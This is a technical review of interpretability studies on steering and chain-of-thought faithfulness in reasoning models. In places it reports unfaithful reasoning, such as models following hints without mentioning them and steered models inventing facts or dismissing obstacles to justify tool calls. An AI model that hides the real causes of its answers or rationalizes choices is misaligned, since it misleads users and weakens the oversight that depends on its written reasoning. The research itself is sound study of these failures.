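Steering works largely by changing how the response opens. In one example, Llama's most likely first tokens without steering were answers or parts of answers, such as "$" and "16", but with steering the most likely was "Let". When He and colleagues steered the single feature at a later token, its effect soon disappeared, since a direct answer may be only about three tokens long.

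The paper doesn't include the simple control of starting the response with "Let" and leaving the activations unchanged. That alone could produce much of the gain, as adding "To" produced much of the gain from Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector.

It's also unclear whether the feature normally triggers reasoning. In 200 GSM8K problems, He and colleagues compared the feature's highest activity in the first 20 tokens under the two prompts. It averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct one, but the values varied so much that their correlation with prompt type was only 0.14. Raising the feature can start the reasoning, but a step-by-step prompt probably works mostly in other ways.

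A suppression experiment is meant to show that the features are also necessary. Removing the contribution of 25 features from Qwen3-4B lowered its step-by-step accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses stayed long. But this intervention acted on the whole prompt and every generated token, so it was far more extensive than the steering. Without a comparison that removes 25 other features of similar size, the drop could be due to general damage to the model.

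Some of the step-by-step baselines look too low. On GPQA, both Qwen models' step-by-step responses averaged just under 512 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a length limit cut most of them off. Both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. He et al. conclude that GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning. But in a later test with a distilled reasoning model, whose responses averaged over 3,500 tokens, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 34.3% to 42.9%, and steering raised it to 41.4%.

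### One position in the cache

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* also describes a change at one token, but this one touches every layer and every head. The researchers build pairs of prompts containing solved examples, with the reasoning included in one version and left out of the other. At each layer l, they average the difference between the two versions in the stored key and value of the last prompt token. After the model has read a new prompt, the software adds these averages to the cache once:

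$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v$$

A one-time change to fixed entries avoids adding the vector again at every token. The paper argues that this avoids the compounding seen in ordinary activation steering, but the changes still accumulate across layers in the first new token. That token picks up an altered value at one layer, and the result passes into the next layer, where it picks up another. Later tokens can then attend to the entries it stores.

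The effects on the text are large and lasting. Across six models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters, steering made responses 1.8 to 4 times as long on average, and longer than a step-by-step prompt did. A single cache edit could also set the format of the reasoning. In a test with only 20 questions per style, a small model was steered with a vector made from each style of reasoning. It followed the intended style in 95% of responses for numbered steps and 90% for argument by analogy, but only 15% for bracketed premises.

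Accuracy changed much less than length. On GSM8K with greedy decoding, it changed by between -1.4 and +0.8 percentage points. With sampling, five of the six models did slightly worse. The largest gain in the main comparison was five points, for Llama-3.2-3B on the ARC-Challenge science questions. Outside that comparison, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 66.2% to 73.6% on a subset of MATH problems, while asking it to think step by step lowered its accuracy to 62.7%.

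Llama-3.2-1B scored 53.7% on ARC-Challenge without steering, and from below 52% to 56.4% with it, depending on the strength tested. Although the paper describes the method as robust to the choice of strength, a poor choice could therefore cancel the benefit, even if the text stays coherent.

### Eight heads near the output

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, limit steering to eight attention heads. For each head, they save the activation at the last prompt token and find the direction θ from the average for questions the model went on to get wrong to the average for those it got right. The spread of activations along that direction is σ. One unit of steering then adds a fixed vector δ to the residual stream:

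$$\delta = W_O\,\sigma\,\theta, \qquad s = (p_+ - p_-)^\top W_U\,\delta$$

Here W_O is the head's output matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and p₊ and p₋ are the frequencies of each first token in correct and incorrect answers. A head gets a high score s if steering it favours first tokens that tend to precede correct answers. The method takes the eight highest-scoring heads from a band of late layers and adds α units of δ for each.

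Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K in all three models:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

The abstract gives an average gain of 16 points, but the gains in the table average 23.0. Leaving out Gemma and using the 65.0% baseline for Llama from the paper's ablations gives an average of about 16.

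A few heads produced most of the effect. Steering a single head raised Llama's score to 75.1%, a little over half of the gain from steering eight. The choice of heads and the steering direction also mattered. On MATH-500, steering the selected heads raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering eight random heads from the same band raised it only to 41.1%. Steering the selected heads in a random direction lowered it to 39.7%.

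Inference-Time Intervention, an older method that chooses heads by how well their activations predict correctness, worked much worse and cut Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 to 23.6%. This is more evidence that a probe can read information that doesn't affect the output. But Dutta and colleagues tried the method only at strengths of 8 to 32 standard deviations, and weaker steering might have done less harm.

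They stress that their method is given only labels for right and wrong answers, never a representation of reasoning. But those labels probably carry information about reasoning. The correct answers tended to begin with "To" and the incorrect ones with "$", and Llama's supposedly direct answers averaged 93 tokens, so many must already have contained some working. The method then selects heads by their effect on this choice of first token.

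The steering strengths are also far outside the normal range. In the published comparison of layer bands, the best setting for Llama was the last layer alone with α = 15.66, so each selected head moved by more than 15 standard deviations along its direction. For Qwen3-4B, the best setting was the last two layers with α = 25.53.

Changing the heads in the last layer does not change the key-value cache, because that layer computes its keys and values from its input, before the heads produce their output, and there is no later layer. Steering there can affect later tokens only by changing which tokens the model writes. Although the shift is large, this is closer to adjusting the probabilities of certain words than to changing the state in which the model reasons.

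### The unsteered prompt matters

All three of these methods were tested with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but the prompts in the unsteered condition differed:

| Change | Unsteered prompt | Unsteered | Steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at the first token | Answer directly, without explanations | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Eight heads | Answer directly | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
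| One position in the cache | No request for a direct answer | 76.3% | 75.8% | 77.6% |

The more strongly the prompt discouraged reasoning, the more steering helped. Steering gave almost no benefit when the model was free to work out its answer. The first two results therefore show that a small intervention can restore reasoning that the prompt had suppressed, but not that it makes the reasoning better.

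In He and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% when steered with five features and 61.1% with a step-by-step prompt. Dutta and colleagues report 92.3% for a step-by-step prompt on the same model and benchmark, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. A shorter token limit may have lowered the baseline that the steered model roughly matched.

### Selected heads at the end of each step

In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues steer individual attention heads while a model is reasoning. Like SEAL, they split the chain of thought into steps at blank lines and use keywords to label the steps that check or change the approach. They then use linear probes on each head to find the heads whose activations best separate these steps from the rest.

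For each selected head, they average the activations at the ends of the labelled steps to get a vector v. Whenever the model finishes a step, they remove the part of the head's activation x that lies along v, and restore the original length:

$$\hat x = \lVert x\rVert\,\frac{x-(x^\top v)\,v}{\lVert x-(x^\top v)\,v\rVert}$$

If v has length 1, the result is perpendicular to v. The change can be large even though the activation's length stays the same. If x has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v, removing the component along v leaves 60% of the length, and the formula stretches the remainder by a factor of 1.67. The activation turns by about 53 degrees.

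Such a large turn is plausible because v is an average, not a difference between two averages, so it includes whatever the head's activations have in common at the ends of steps, even things unrelated to checking. Hu and colleagues removed this shared part before steering, while Zhang and colleagues only projected v onto the main directions in which the layer's activations vary.

The method also uses more heads than the paper implies by calling them a small subset. A preliminary experiment used the top 7% of heads, and the description of the method gives 10%, but the default in the main tests is about 38%. The method does intervene at relatively few positions. In the preliminary experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged about 23 steps per MATH-500 problem, so the method would intervene about 23 times in a response that could run to thousands of tokens.

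Even a few interventions changed the length of the reasoning considerably. In one example, the unedited solution took 17 steps. Suppressing the vector after step 9 shortened the solution to 12 steps, and amplifying it after step 10 lengthened it to 45. All three solutions reached the correct answer. Changing the 7% of heads with the lowest probe accuracy hardly affected the number of steps.

On MATH-500, the full method reduced the same model's average response from 5,497 to 4,106 tokens, and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.8%. Dynasor, which stops the reasoning early when the answers become consistent, did better on both measures, with 89.0% accuracy and 3,267 tokens. The most striking accuracy gain was on AMC23, from 72.5% to 90.0%. That set has only 40 competition problems, so the gain amounts to seven more correct answers.

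Other gains are harder to trust. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, one table shows accuracy rising from 20.0% to 30.0%, and another from 17.0% to 20.3%. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model improves from 32.3% to 40.9%, but Cheng and colleagues measured 60.5% for the same model without steering, using the same sampling settings and length limit. A problem with the prompt or answer extraction may have lowered the baseline, and part of the gain could come from steering happening to avoid that problem.

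### One token where the model proposes an answer

In their single-token experiments, Cheng and colleagues add a vector at one layer, at the last token of a sentence that proposes an answer. The confidence and commitment vectors described earlier both change the probability of backtracking there, but they work best at different depths. In Olmo, the best layer was 23 for the confidence vector and 43 for the commitment vector. Although each vector is added at only one token, steering with the confidence vector therefore alters cache entries in twenty more layers than steering with the commitment vector does.

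The immediate effect of steering is much larger than the later one. At proposals after which the model had originally backtracked, adding the confidence vector lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 47.9% in Olmo, 70.3% in Qwen and 70.8% in the distilled model. But the share of continuations that ended their reasoning within 128 tokens, the measure used earlier to compare steering with text edits, rose far less. In many cases, the model must have continued reasoning without first writing a backtracking word such as "Wait".

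Steering had more lasting effects when it continued after the proposal. At the best strength for each model, adding the confidence vector to every new token shortened the remaining response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals. Subtracting the vector lengthened the remaining response by 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case.

Steering at one token also requires knowing which token to choose. Cheng and colleagues found the proposals by having another language model read the finished response, which isn't possible while the model is still writing. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the base model writes the text, a reasoning model helps determine when to steer, and vectors from the base model produce the reasoning behaviours. The share of the reasoning model's performance that this recovered depended strongly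 on how that model was trained, and was roughly 76% for reinforcement learning. We can't credit the vectors alone for this result, since the reasoning model also contributes information about what is needed at each point.

### Few changes and small disturbances

Counting places ignores how far each one moves. Dutta and colleagues partly correct for this when they compare layer bands, by matching the total length of the vectors added to the residual stream. A fairer comparison between methods would also sum over tokens and divide each change by the length of the activation it alters:

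$$D = \sum_{t \in T}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{\lVert \Delta h_{t,s}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t,s}\rVert}$$

T is the set of tokens changed, and S is the set of layers or heads changed. If the activation vectors have similar lengths, adding a vector to one token at strength 1 makes the same total change as adding it to ten tokens at strength 0.1. Adding it at strength 0.1 to every token in a 10,000-token response makes a total change 1,000 times as large.

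But this total can't predict what happens afterwards. The first token can determine whether a model writes any reasoning at all, and every later token then depends on that choice. By the time a model proposes an answer, it has usually written a long chain of thought, and the unaltered text before the proposal may lead it back to checking. Size, extent and downstream effect therefore need separate columns:

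| Change | Extent | Size | Downstream effect | Missing from the main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at the first token | One token and layer, 1 to 10 features | 15 to 70 times the feature's average size | Llama writes 83 tokens on GSM8K, not 17 | Size relative to the activation; a test with only the first word changed |
| Position in the cache | One token, all layers and heads | Best near 0.3 (keys) and 6 (values) times the average difference in one test | Responses 1.8 to 4 times as long | Size relative to the stored vectors |
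| Heads near the output | Eight heads, in the last layer for Llama | 15.66 standard deviations per head for Llama | Llama writes 143 tokens on GSM8K, not 93 | Which generated tokens receive the change |
| Heads at the ends of steps | One token per step, about 38% of heads | A turn until perpendicular to the vector | Up to 37.6% fewer tokens | The typical angle of the turn |
| Vector at a proposal | One token and layer | One full average difference | 10.5 to 26.2% more continuations stop within 128 tokens | Size relative to the activation; accuracy after the single change |

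The downstream effects in the table are measured in different ways, so they can't be ranked. To compare them, researchers could sample rollouts from the same point with and without each change, then calculate the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers and the difference in rollout length. Rebuilding the cache without steering, as suggested earlier for Prefix Steering, would then show how much of the effect comes from the text.

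## Tests of whether the model uses the steps it writes

Resampling can show that a sentence affects the answer, but not how its content reaches later steps. Some researchers trace this path by measuring and blocking attention, the part of the model that carries information between tokens. Others edit activations to test whether the model relies on a written step, or whether its choice was fixed before it wrote anything.

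### Attention heads that pick out sentences

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. If a_ij is the average attention from sentence i back to sentence j, the score of sentence j is its average over the set L_j of sentences at least four places later:

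$$r_j = \frac{1}{|L_j|}\sum_{i \in L_j} a_{ij}$$

They then calculated the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is high when a few sentences stand far above the rest:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2\Big)^2}$$

If a head gives one sentence in ten a score of 1 and the others 0, the kurtosis of its scores is about 8.1, compared with 1 if it gives half of them a score of 1. Heads with high kurtosis are called receiver heads.

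A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so some heads consistently act as receiver heads. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to attend most to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Most of this agreement therefore isn't specific to receiver heads. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that contained planning, doubt or checks of earlier work, and little to calculations.

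To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues removed them and ran the model 16 times on each of 32 problems. As a control, they removed equal numbers of other heads from the same layers. Accuracy with all heads in place was 64.1%.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Only the difference at 512 heads was clearly significant (p = 0.02). Removing 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect, even though the 128 receiver heads included the 16 used to score sentences. So receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads when very many are removed, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs the few that focus most sharply. It also can't show that losing attention to key sentences caused the effect, because removing a head also removes everything else that head does.

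### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention suppression stops later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence. Its effect on a later sentence is the log KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without suppression, averaged over that sentence's tokens.

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including effects that pass through later sentences, while suppression is meant to isolate its direct effect. In the ticket problem, suppressing "Four tickets cost 4 × 3 = 12 euros" might hardly change the prediction of 8 after "20 − 12 =", because the 12 is repeated there. Resampling the sentence could change both the 12 and the 8.

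The two methods agreed modestly. The rank correlation between their effects was positive in 19 of 20 responses and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. One method's ranking therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in the other's (the square of the correlation), or 12% for nearby sentences. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy.

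The correlations suggest that the methods detect some of the same links between sentences, but are too low to confirm any particular link. Part of the agreement may come from distance alone, if both methods find larger effects between nearby sentences. Correlating the results from two halves of the rollouts would show how much of the disagreement is due to noise.

The paper nevertheless uses suppression to trace individual links between sentences in the base-16 problem described earlier. The strongest links run from the sentence that doubts the answer of 20 bits to the later remark that the new calculation gives 19, and from that remark to the question of why the two answers differ. This is a plausible account of how the model corrected itself, but a reader could have guessed it from the text alone.

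### Scoring a single step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by adding a random offset of up to 3, in either direction, to the numbers in it. They then cut the text after the step, force the model to answer, and measure its confidence in the answer it gave after its full chain of thought.

They do this once with the earlier steps intact (C = 1) and once with the numbers in those steps changed too (C = 0). With X = 1 for the original step and X = 0 for the altered one, the effect in each context is

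$$\mathrm{ATE}(c) = \Pr(y^* \mid C{=}c,\, X{=}1) - \Pr(y^* \mid C{=}c,\, X{=}0)$$

and the true-thinking score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\mathrm{ATE}(1)| + |\mathrm{ATE}(0)|\big)$$

Suppose the step is "20 − 12 = 8". Changing its numbers lowers the confidence in 8 from 0.95 to 0.35 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when the earlier text is altered. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.60 and 0.50, which is 0.55. Altering the earlier text is meant to catch steps that would be sufficient by themselves but look unnecessary because other steps contain the same information.

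Few steps score that high. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the average score on problems from the AIME competition was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps decorative if they score 0.005 or less. By that definition, nearly 60% of steps on MATH problems were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 (a trillion-parameter model) and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B.

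"Decorative" is too strong for many of these steps, because the score inherits forced answering's tendency to underrate early steps. If the model can't yet give the right answer at some step, its confidence in y* is near zero in all four conditions, so the score is near zero too, even if everything later depends on that step. Zhao and colleagues did find higher scores later in the reasoning, as expected if the score underrates early steps.

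Changing a written step to see whether the model uses it can understate the role of checks. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano had already simplified an expression to cot x when it wrote a check, and changing the numbers in the check moved the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. The check found no error, so it gave the model no reason to change its answer, but it could have done so if it had found one.

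A training experiment gives better evidence that many steps are dispensable. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 chains of thought and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on what remained. On MATH, accuracy stayed at 88% while responses shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. Zhao and colleagues report this as a 66% reduction, but it is 33%. The result shows that a model can learn to do without such steps, but not that the original model ignored them.

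### Making the model use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a direction that controls whether a step has any influence. They took the average activation at the end of steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps scoring zero. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector at every token of a step containing false numbers.

The engagement test used cases where the model answered correctly despite the false step. If adding the vector made the answer wrong, the model was counted as having used the step. The disengagement test used cases where the false step had misled the model, and measured how often subtracting the vector restored the right answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped at the best layer, as a range over three sets of math problems.

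| Model | Engage: their vector | Engage: random vector | Disengage: their vector | Disengage: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8–55.5 | 1.5–4.0 | 53.6–69.2 | 21.4–30.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0–38.0 | 2.5–5.0 | 35.3–54.2 | 20.6–47.9 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 35.7–59.5 | 4.5–21.5 | 54.5–91.2 | 44.6–76.5 |

The paper describes the disengagement effects as far stronger than those of random vectors, but they exceed them by only 6 to 39 percentage points. Almost any disturbance may make a false number harder for the model to read, and the model can then rely on its earlier steps instead. The engagement results are more convincing because random vectors seldom produced the effect, but the test counts any wrong answer as engagement. If a false step said that the tickets cost 14 euros, an answer of 6 would show that the model had used the 14, but an answer of 11 might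 only show that steering had confused it.

Adding the vector raised attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32.3%. A further test used cases where the model had written a correct check but followed earlier errors instead. Adding the vector to the check recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases at the best layer. So a written step's influence depends partly on how the model represents it, not only on its wording.

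### A choice that shows before the reasoning starts

A model that can call software tools has to decide whether a request needs one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict this choice from activations just before the first reasoning token. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

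The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end. Their predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80% of the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model encodes a decision before it deliberates.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt often reveals the choice. Some When2Call prompts list no tools. The BFCL test combines one collection in which the tools don't fit the request with another in which they do, so a probe could succeed by recognising which collection a prompt came from. The main results include no classifier trained on the words alone, which would show how much the activations add. In Mendi and Bent's group conversations, where the words predicted the decision to speak poorly, that decision became readable only at the end of the reasoning.

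To test for a causal role, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average pre-reasoning activation in no-tool cases from the average in tool cases and steered with the difference. The table shows how many of 100 choices changed at the strongest steering setting, with results for Qwen's non-thinking mode in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
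| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 (18) | 62 (29) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 (20) | 53 (27) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%, though the lowest value at this setting is 11%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so general disturbance doesn't explain the effect.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the early signal. The researchers built the vector from activations before the reasoning, then applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the vector could have acted on the reasoning itself or directly on the final choice. Qwen was also easier to steer with thinking on than off. If the choice had been fixed beforehand and the reasoning had no effect on it, thinking should have made little difference to how easily the model was steered.

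### Reasons for a choice that steering induced

One user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it also noted that the tool didn't match the request, but treated it as a play command and set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models sort the steered responses into six categories, including one for no meaningful difference from the unsteered response. Adding up the flips on which both judges agreed, none of which fell into that category, gives a clear difference between the two directions:

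| How the steered reasoning changed | Induced calls (161 flips) | Suppressed calls (88 flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Hesitated much longer | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |

Of the 161 induced calls, 156 came with invented support or a dismissed obstacle, while suppressed calls mostly came with hesitation or wavering. The task explains part of this difference. In the induced cases, the model had originally found no good reason to call a tool, often because no tool fitted or a required detail was missing, so to call one it had to invent something or ignore the problem. To drop a justified call, it only had to find something unclear. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered Qwen treated the missing state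 as a problem and asked for more details.

Calling these reasons rationalizations also assumes that the model chose before it wrote them. The vector may instead have produced the bad argument, which may then have led to the call. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model, much as Macar and colleagues did with hinted reasoning, would help separate these explanations. If the unsteered model also set the volume to 100, the written argument would be enough to cause the call.

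### Sub-answers that form in the text

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a different pattern in arithmetic. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the models how to write out each step, including B = 5 and A = 1 + 5, before giving A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, token position and layer, and tested the probes on sums not used in training.

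Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the probes read A with at most 26% accuracy before the written steps began and at least 93% during them. B, which takes only one addition to compute, was partly readable beforehand, with 29 to 67% accuracy, and became fully readable only around when the model wrote its value. A reading that late may only detect the next token, as Han and colleagues showed with their puzzles, so the low accuracy beforehand is more informative.

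Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from a problem with a different answer. Patching the later written steps often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but patching the original question had little effect. To produce the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the model reused the result from the written step "B = 5" instead of adding 2 and 3 again from "B = 2 + 3".

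Kudo and colleagues kept the written steps fixed while they patched the question, so the patch couldn't lead the model to write different steps, and the correct numbers stayed in the text. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the written steps once they are there. The study doesn't examine whether those steps justify a conclusion the model had already reached.

These results are compatible with the tool-use study. A model can often judge from the prompt whether a tool fits, but it has to calculate the result of two additions. The models in the arithmetic study were also following a format from examples, and most problems there needed more than one step. Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% right when it had to answer without writing any steps, so it could often do the calculation internally, but it used the steps when it wrote them out.

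### The argument that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default study reasoning as a process in the activations. The paper compares three hypotheses about what mainly produces multi-step reasoning: the sequence of internal states that carry intermediate results, the written text, or simply the additional computation that comes with a longer response. Its case for internal states has four premises:

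1. Written reasoning is often incomplete or unfaithful.
2. Activations often contain relevant information before the text states it.
3. Changing activations can change or improve reasoning, sometimes without a prompt for a chain of thought.
4. Additional computation explains why longer reasoning helps, but not why particular internal states matter.

There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, especially from tests in which models follow hints without mentioning them. This evidence shows that the text can leave out a cause of the answer, but it doesn't show that the written steps have no effect. The models Kudo and colleagues studied clearly used the steps they wrote.

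Whether information appears early depends on the task. The tool-use probes suggest that it does, though they lack a control for the prompt's words. The arithmetic probes count against it. Wang accepts that probes alone show only when information can be predicted, and gives more weight to interventions.

However, the interventions often depend on the text the model writes. He and colleagues' steering of a few features, described earlier, made Llama write out its working instead of answering directly, although Wang cites it as a way to improve reasoning without prompting for a chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues' vector changes how much a written step influences the answer, so both the text and the activations play a role.

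The point about computation is reasonable, since an unrelated vector of similar size didn't change tool choices. But few of these experiments control for the amount of computation. For example, when steering changed Qwen's choice on When2Call from no tool to a tool, the average length of its reasoning also grew from 420 to 735 tokens.

A more basic difficulty is that text can affect a model only through activations. Kudo and colleagues changed the answer by patching the activations at "B = 5" while leaving the words alone. This result supports the latent and textual hypotheses equally well, because those activations largely encoded what the model had just written. Wang limits the latent hypothesis to states that carry intermediate results, but this doesn't distinguish a result the model computed internally from one it read in its own text.

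Wang proposes a fairer test with six conditions: an unchanged baseline, a meaningful text change, a text change that uses as much computation but lacks the relevant meaning, a targeted change to activations, a sham change to activations, and extra computation alone. Researchers should also decide in advance which pattern of results would support each hypothesis.

In Wang's experiments, latent methods led by 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K-Platinum, a revised set of grade-school problems. Methods that changed the text led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, and methods that added computation led by 3.4 points on MATH. No approach clearly won on a programming benchmark. The HotpotQA setup made the written plan necessary for success, which gave the text methods a built-in advantage. Wang classifies MATH as a task dominated by search, but many of the studies described here use it as an ordinary reasoning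 test. If computation matters most on MATH, the latent hypothesis is a weak default for much of this research. The results fit Wang's more cautious conclusion, that the answer depends on the task, better than they fit the paper's title.

### Control and normal use

Even a successful probe and a successful steering experiment don't together show that a model normally uses a direction. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever this score is positive:

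$$s = 3x + z$$

Here x measures how well the tool fits the request and ranges from −1 to 1. The value z is the activation's position along another direction, and in ordinary prompts it happens to equal 0.1x. A probe on z would predict every choice, because z has the same sign as x. Adding 4 to z would make the model call a tool for every request. But z normally contributes only about 3% of the score, and removing it would change no choices.

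Steering strength matters for the same reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues define their vector so that adding it once moves the average no-tool activation to the average tool activation. In most of their experiments, the strongest setting added it 12 times. Adding it 4 times changed only 3 to 16% of choices in thinking mode on When2Call. If the model relied mainly on this signal, a much smaller multiple should have been enough. These multiples may mean less if the researchers rescaled the vector first, which the paper doesn't mention.

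Activation patching avoids some of this problem because the inserted activations come from a real problem and have a natural size. For the tool choice, a researcher could apply the same idea to the one direction in question. With v̂ as the steering vector scaled to length 1, the edit would replace only the part of a no-tool activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{no tool}} + \hat v\,\hat v^\top\big(h_{\text{tool}} - h_{\text{no tool}}\big)$$

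The researcher would do this only at the last token of the prompt, then let the model reason without further changes. If many choices flipped, the early signal would influence them at its normal strength. A second experiment could set the component along v̂ to its average value for every prompt. If the choices stayed the same, the model wouldn't need that direction to make them, even if a probe could read it well.

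## Side effects of steering, and whether models notice it

Steering experiments usually measure the behaviour they target, and often accuracy and length as well. The same steering vector may also change how readily a model refuses a harmful request or admits uncertainty. If the model can detect that its activations have changed, part of its response may be a reaction to noticing the change.

### Effects on other behaviours

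In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They used three chat models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) and 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative and refusal. They made a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and added it to every token at one middle layer. Around 50 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were made for.

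The researchers steered with each vector at five strengths and sampled four responses to each of 96 prompts at each strength. Another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, M_ij, is the slope of a line fitted to the scores for j against the steering strength for i.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in all three models. Vectors that made responses more elaborate also increased initiative and depth of explanation, and vectors that made responses terse reduced both. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects, so they weren't just due to longer answers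 scoring higher.

One of the 67 behaviours, the tendency to verify, resembles the checking that many reasoning vectors target. Ong and colleagues could steer it in two of the models but found no usable range of steering strengths in Gemma-3-12B.

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which researchers often use to check for side effects, can't predict opposite effects because it is the same in both directions. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variance.

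### Forecasting a side effect

To forecast side effects without steering, Ong and colleagues use two components trained on ordinary responses. A linear map W predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steering layer. A linear probe r_j at the later layer predicts how strongly a response shows behaviour j. For a steering vector v_i, the forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

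The map estimates what the added vector becomes after passing through the intervening layers, and the probe measures how much of behaviour j the result contains.

Each behaviour has both a steering vector and a separate probe, so the forecast can be asymmetric. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, behaviour A has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and behaviour B has the vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). The forecast is then that steering A changes B by 0.5 and steering B changes A by −0.5. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no interaction.

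The table shows the rank correlation between each method's ranking of side effects and the measured effects, for a steered behaviour the method had no data on.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
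| Agreement between two halves of the measurements | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

Side effects are less predictable than the paper's phrase "remarkably forecastable" suggests. The forecasts correlate with the measured effects at below 0.4, while the measurements agree with each other at 0.83 or more. These results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised well. The forecasts are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, they got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For the size of an effect, a better predictor was how strongly the affected behaviour had responded to other vectors.

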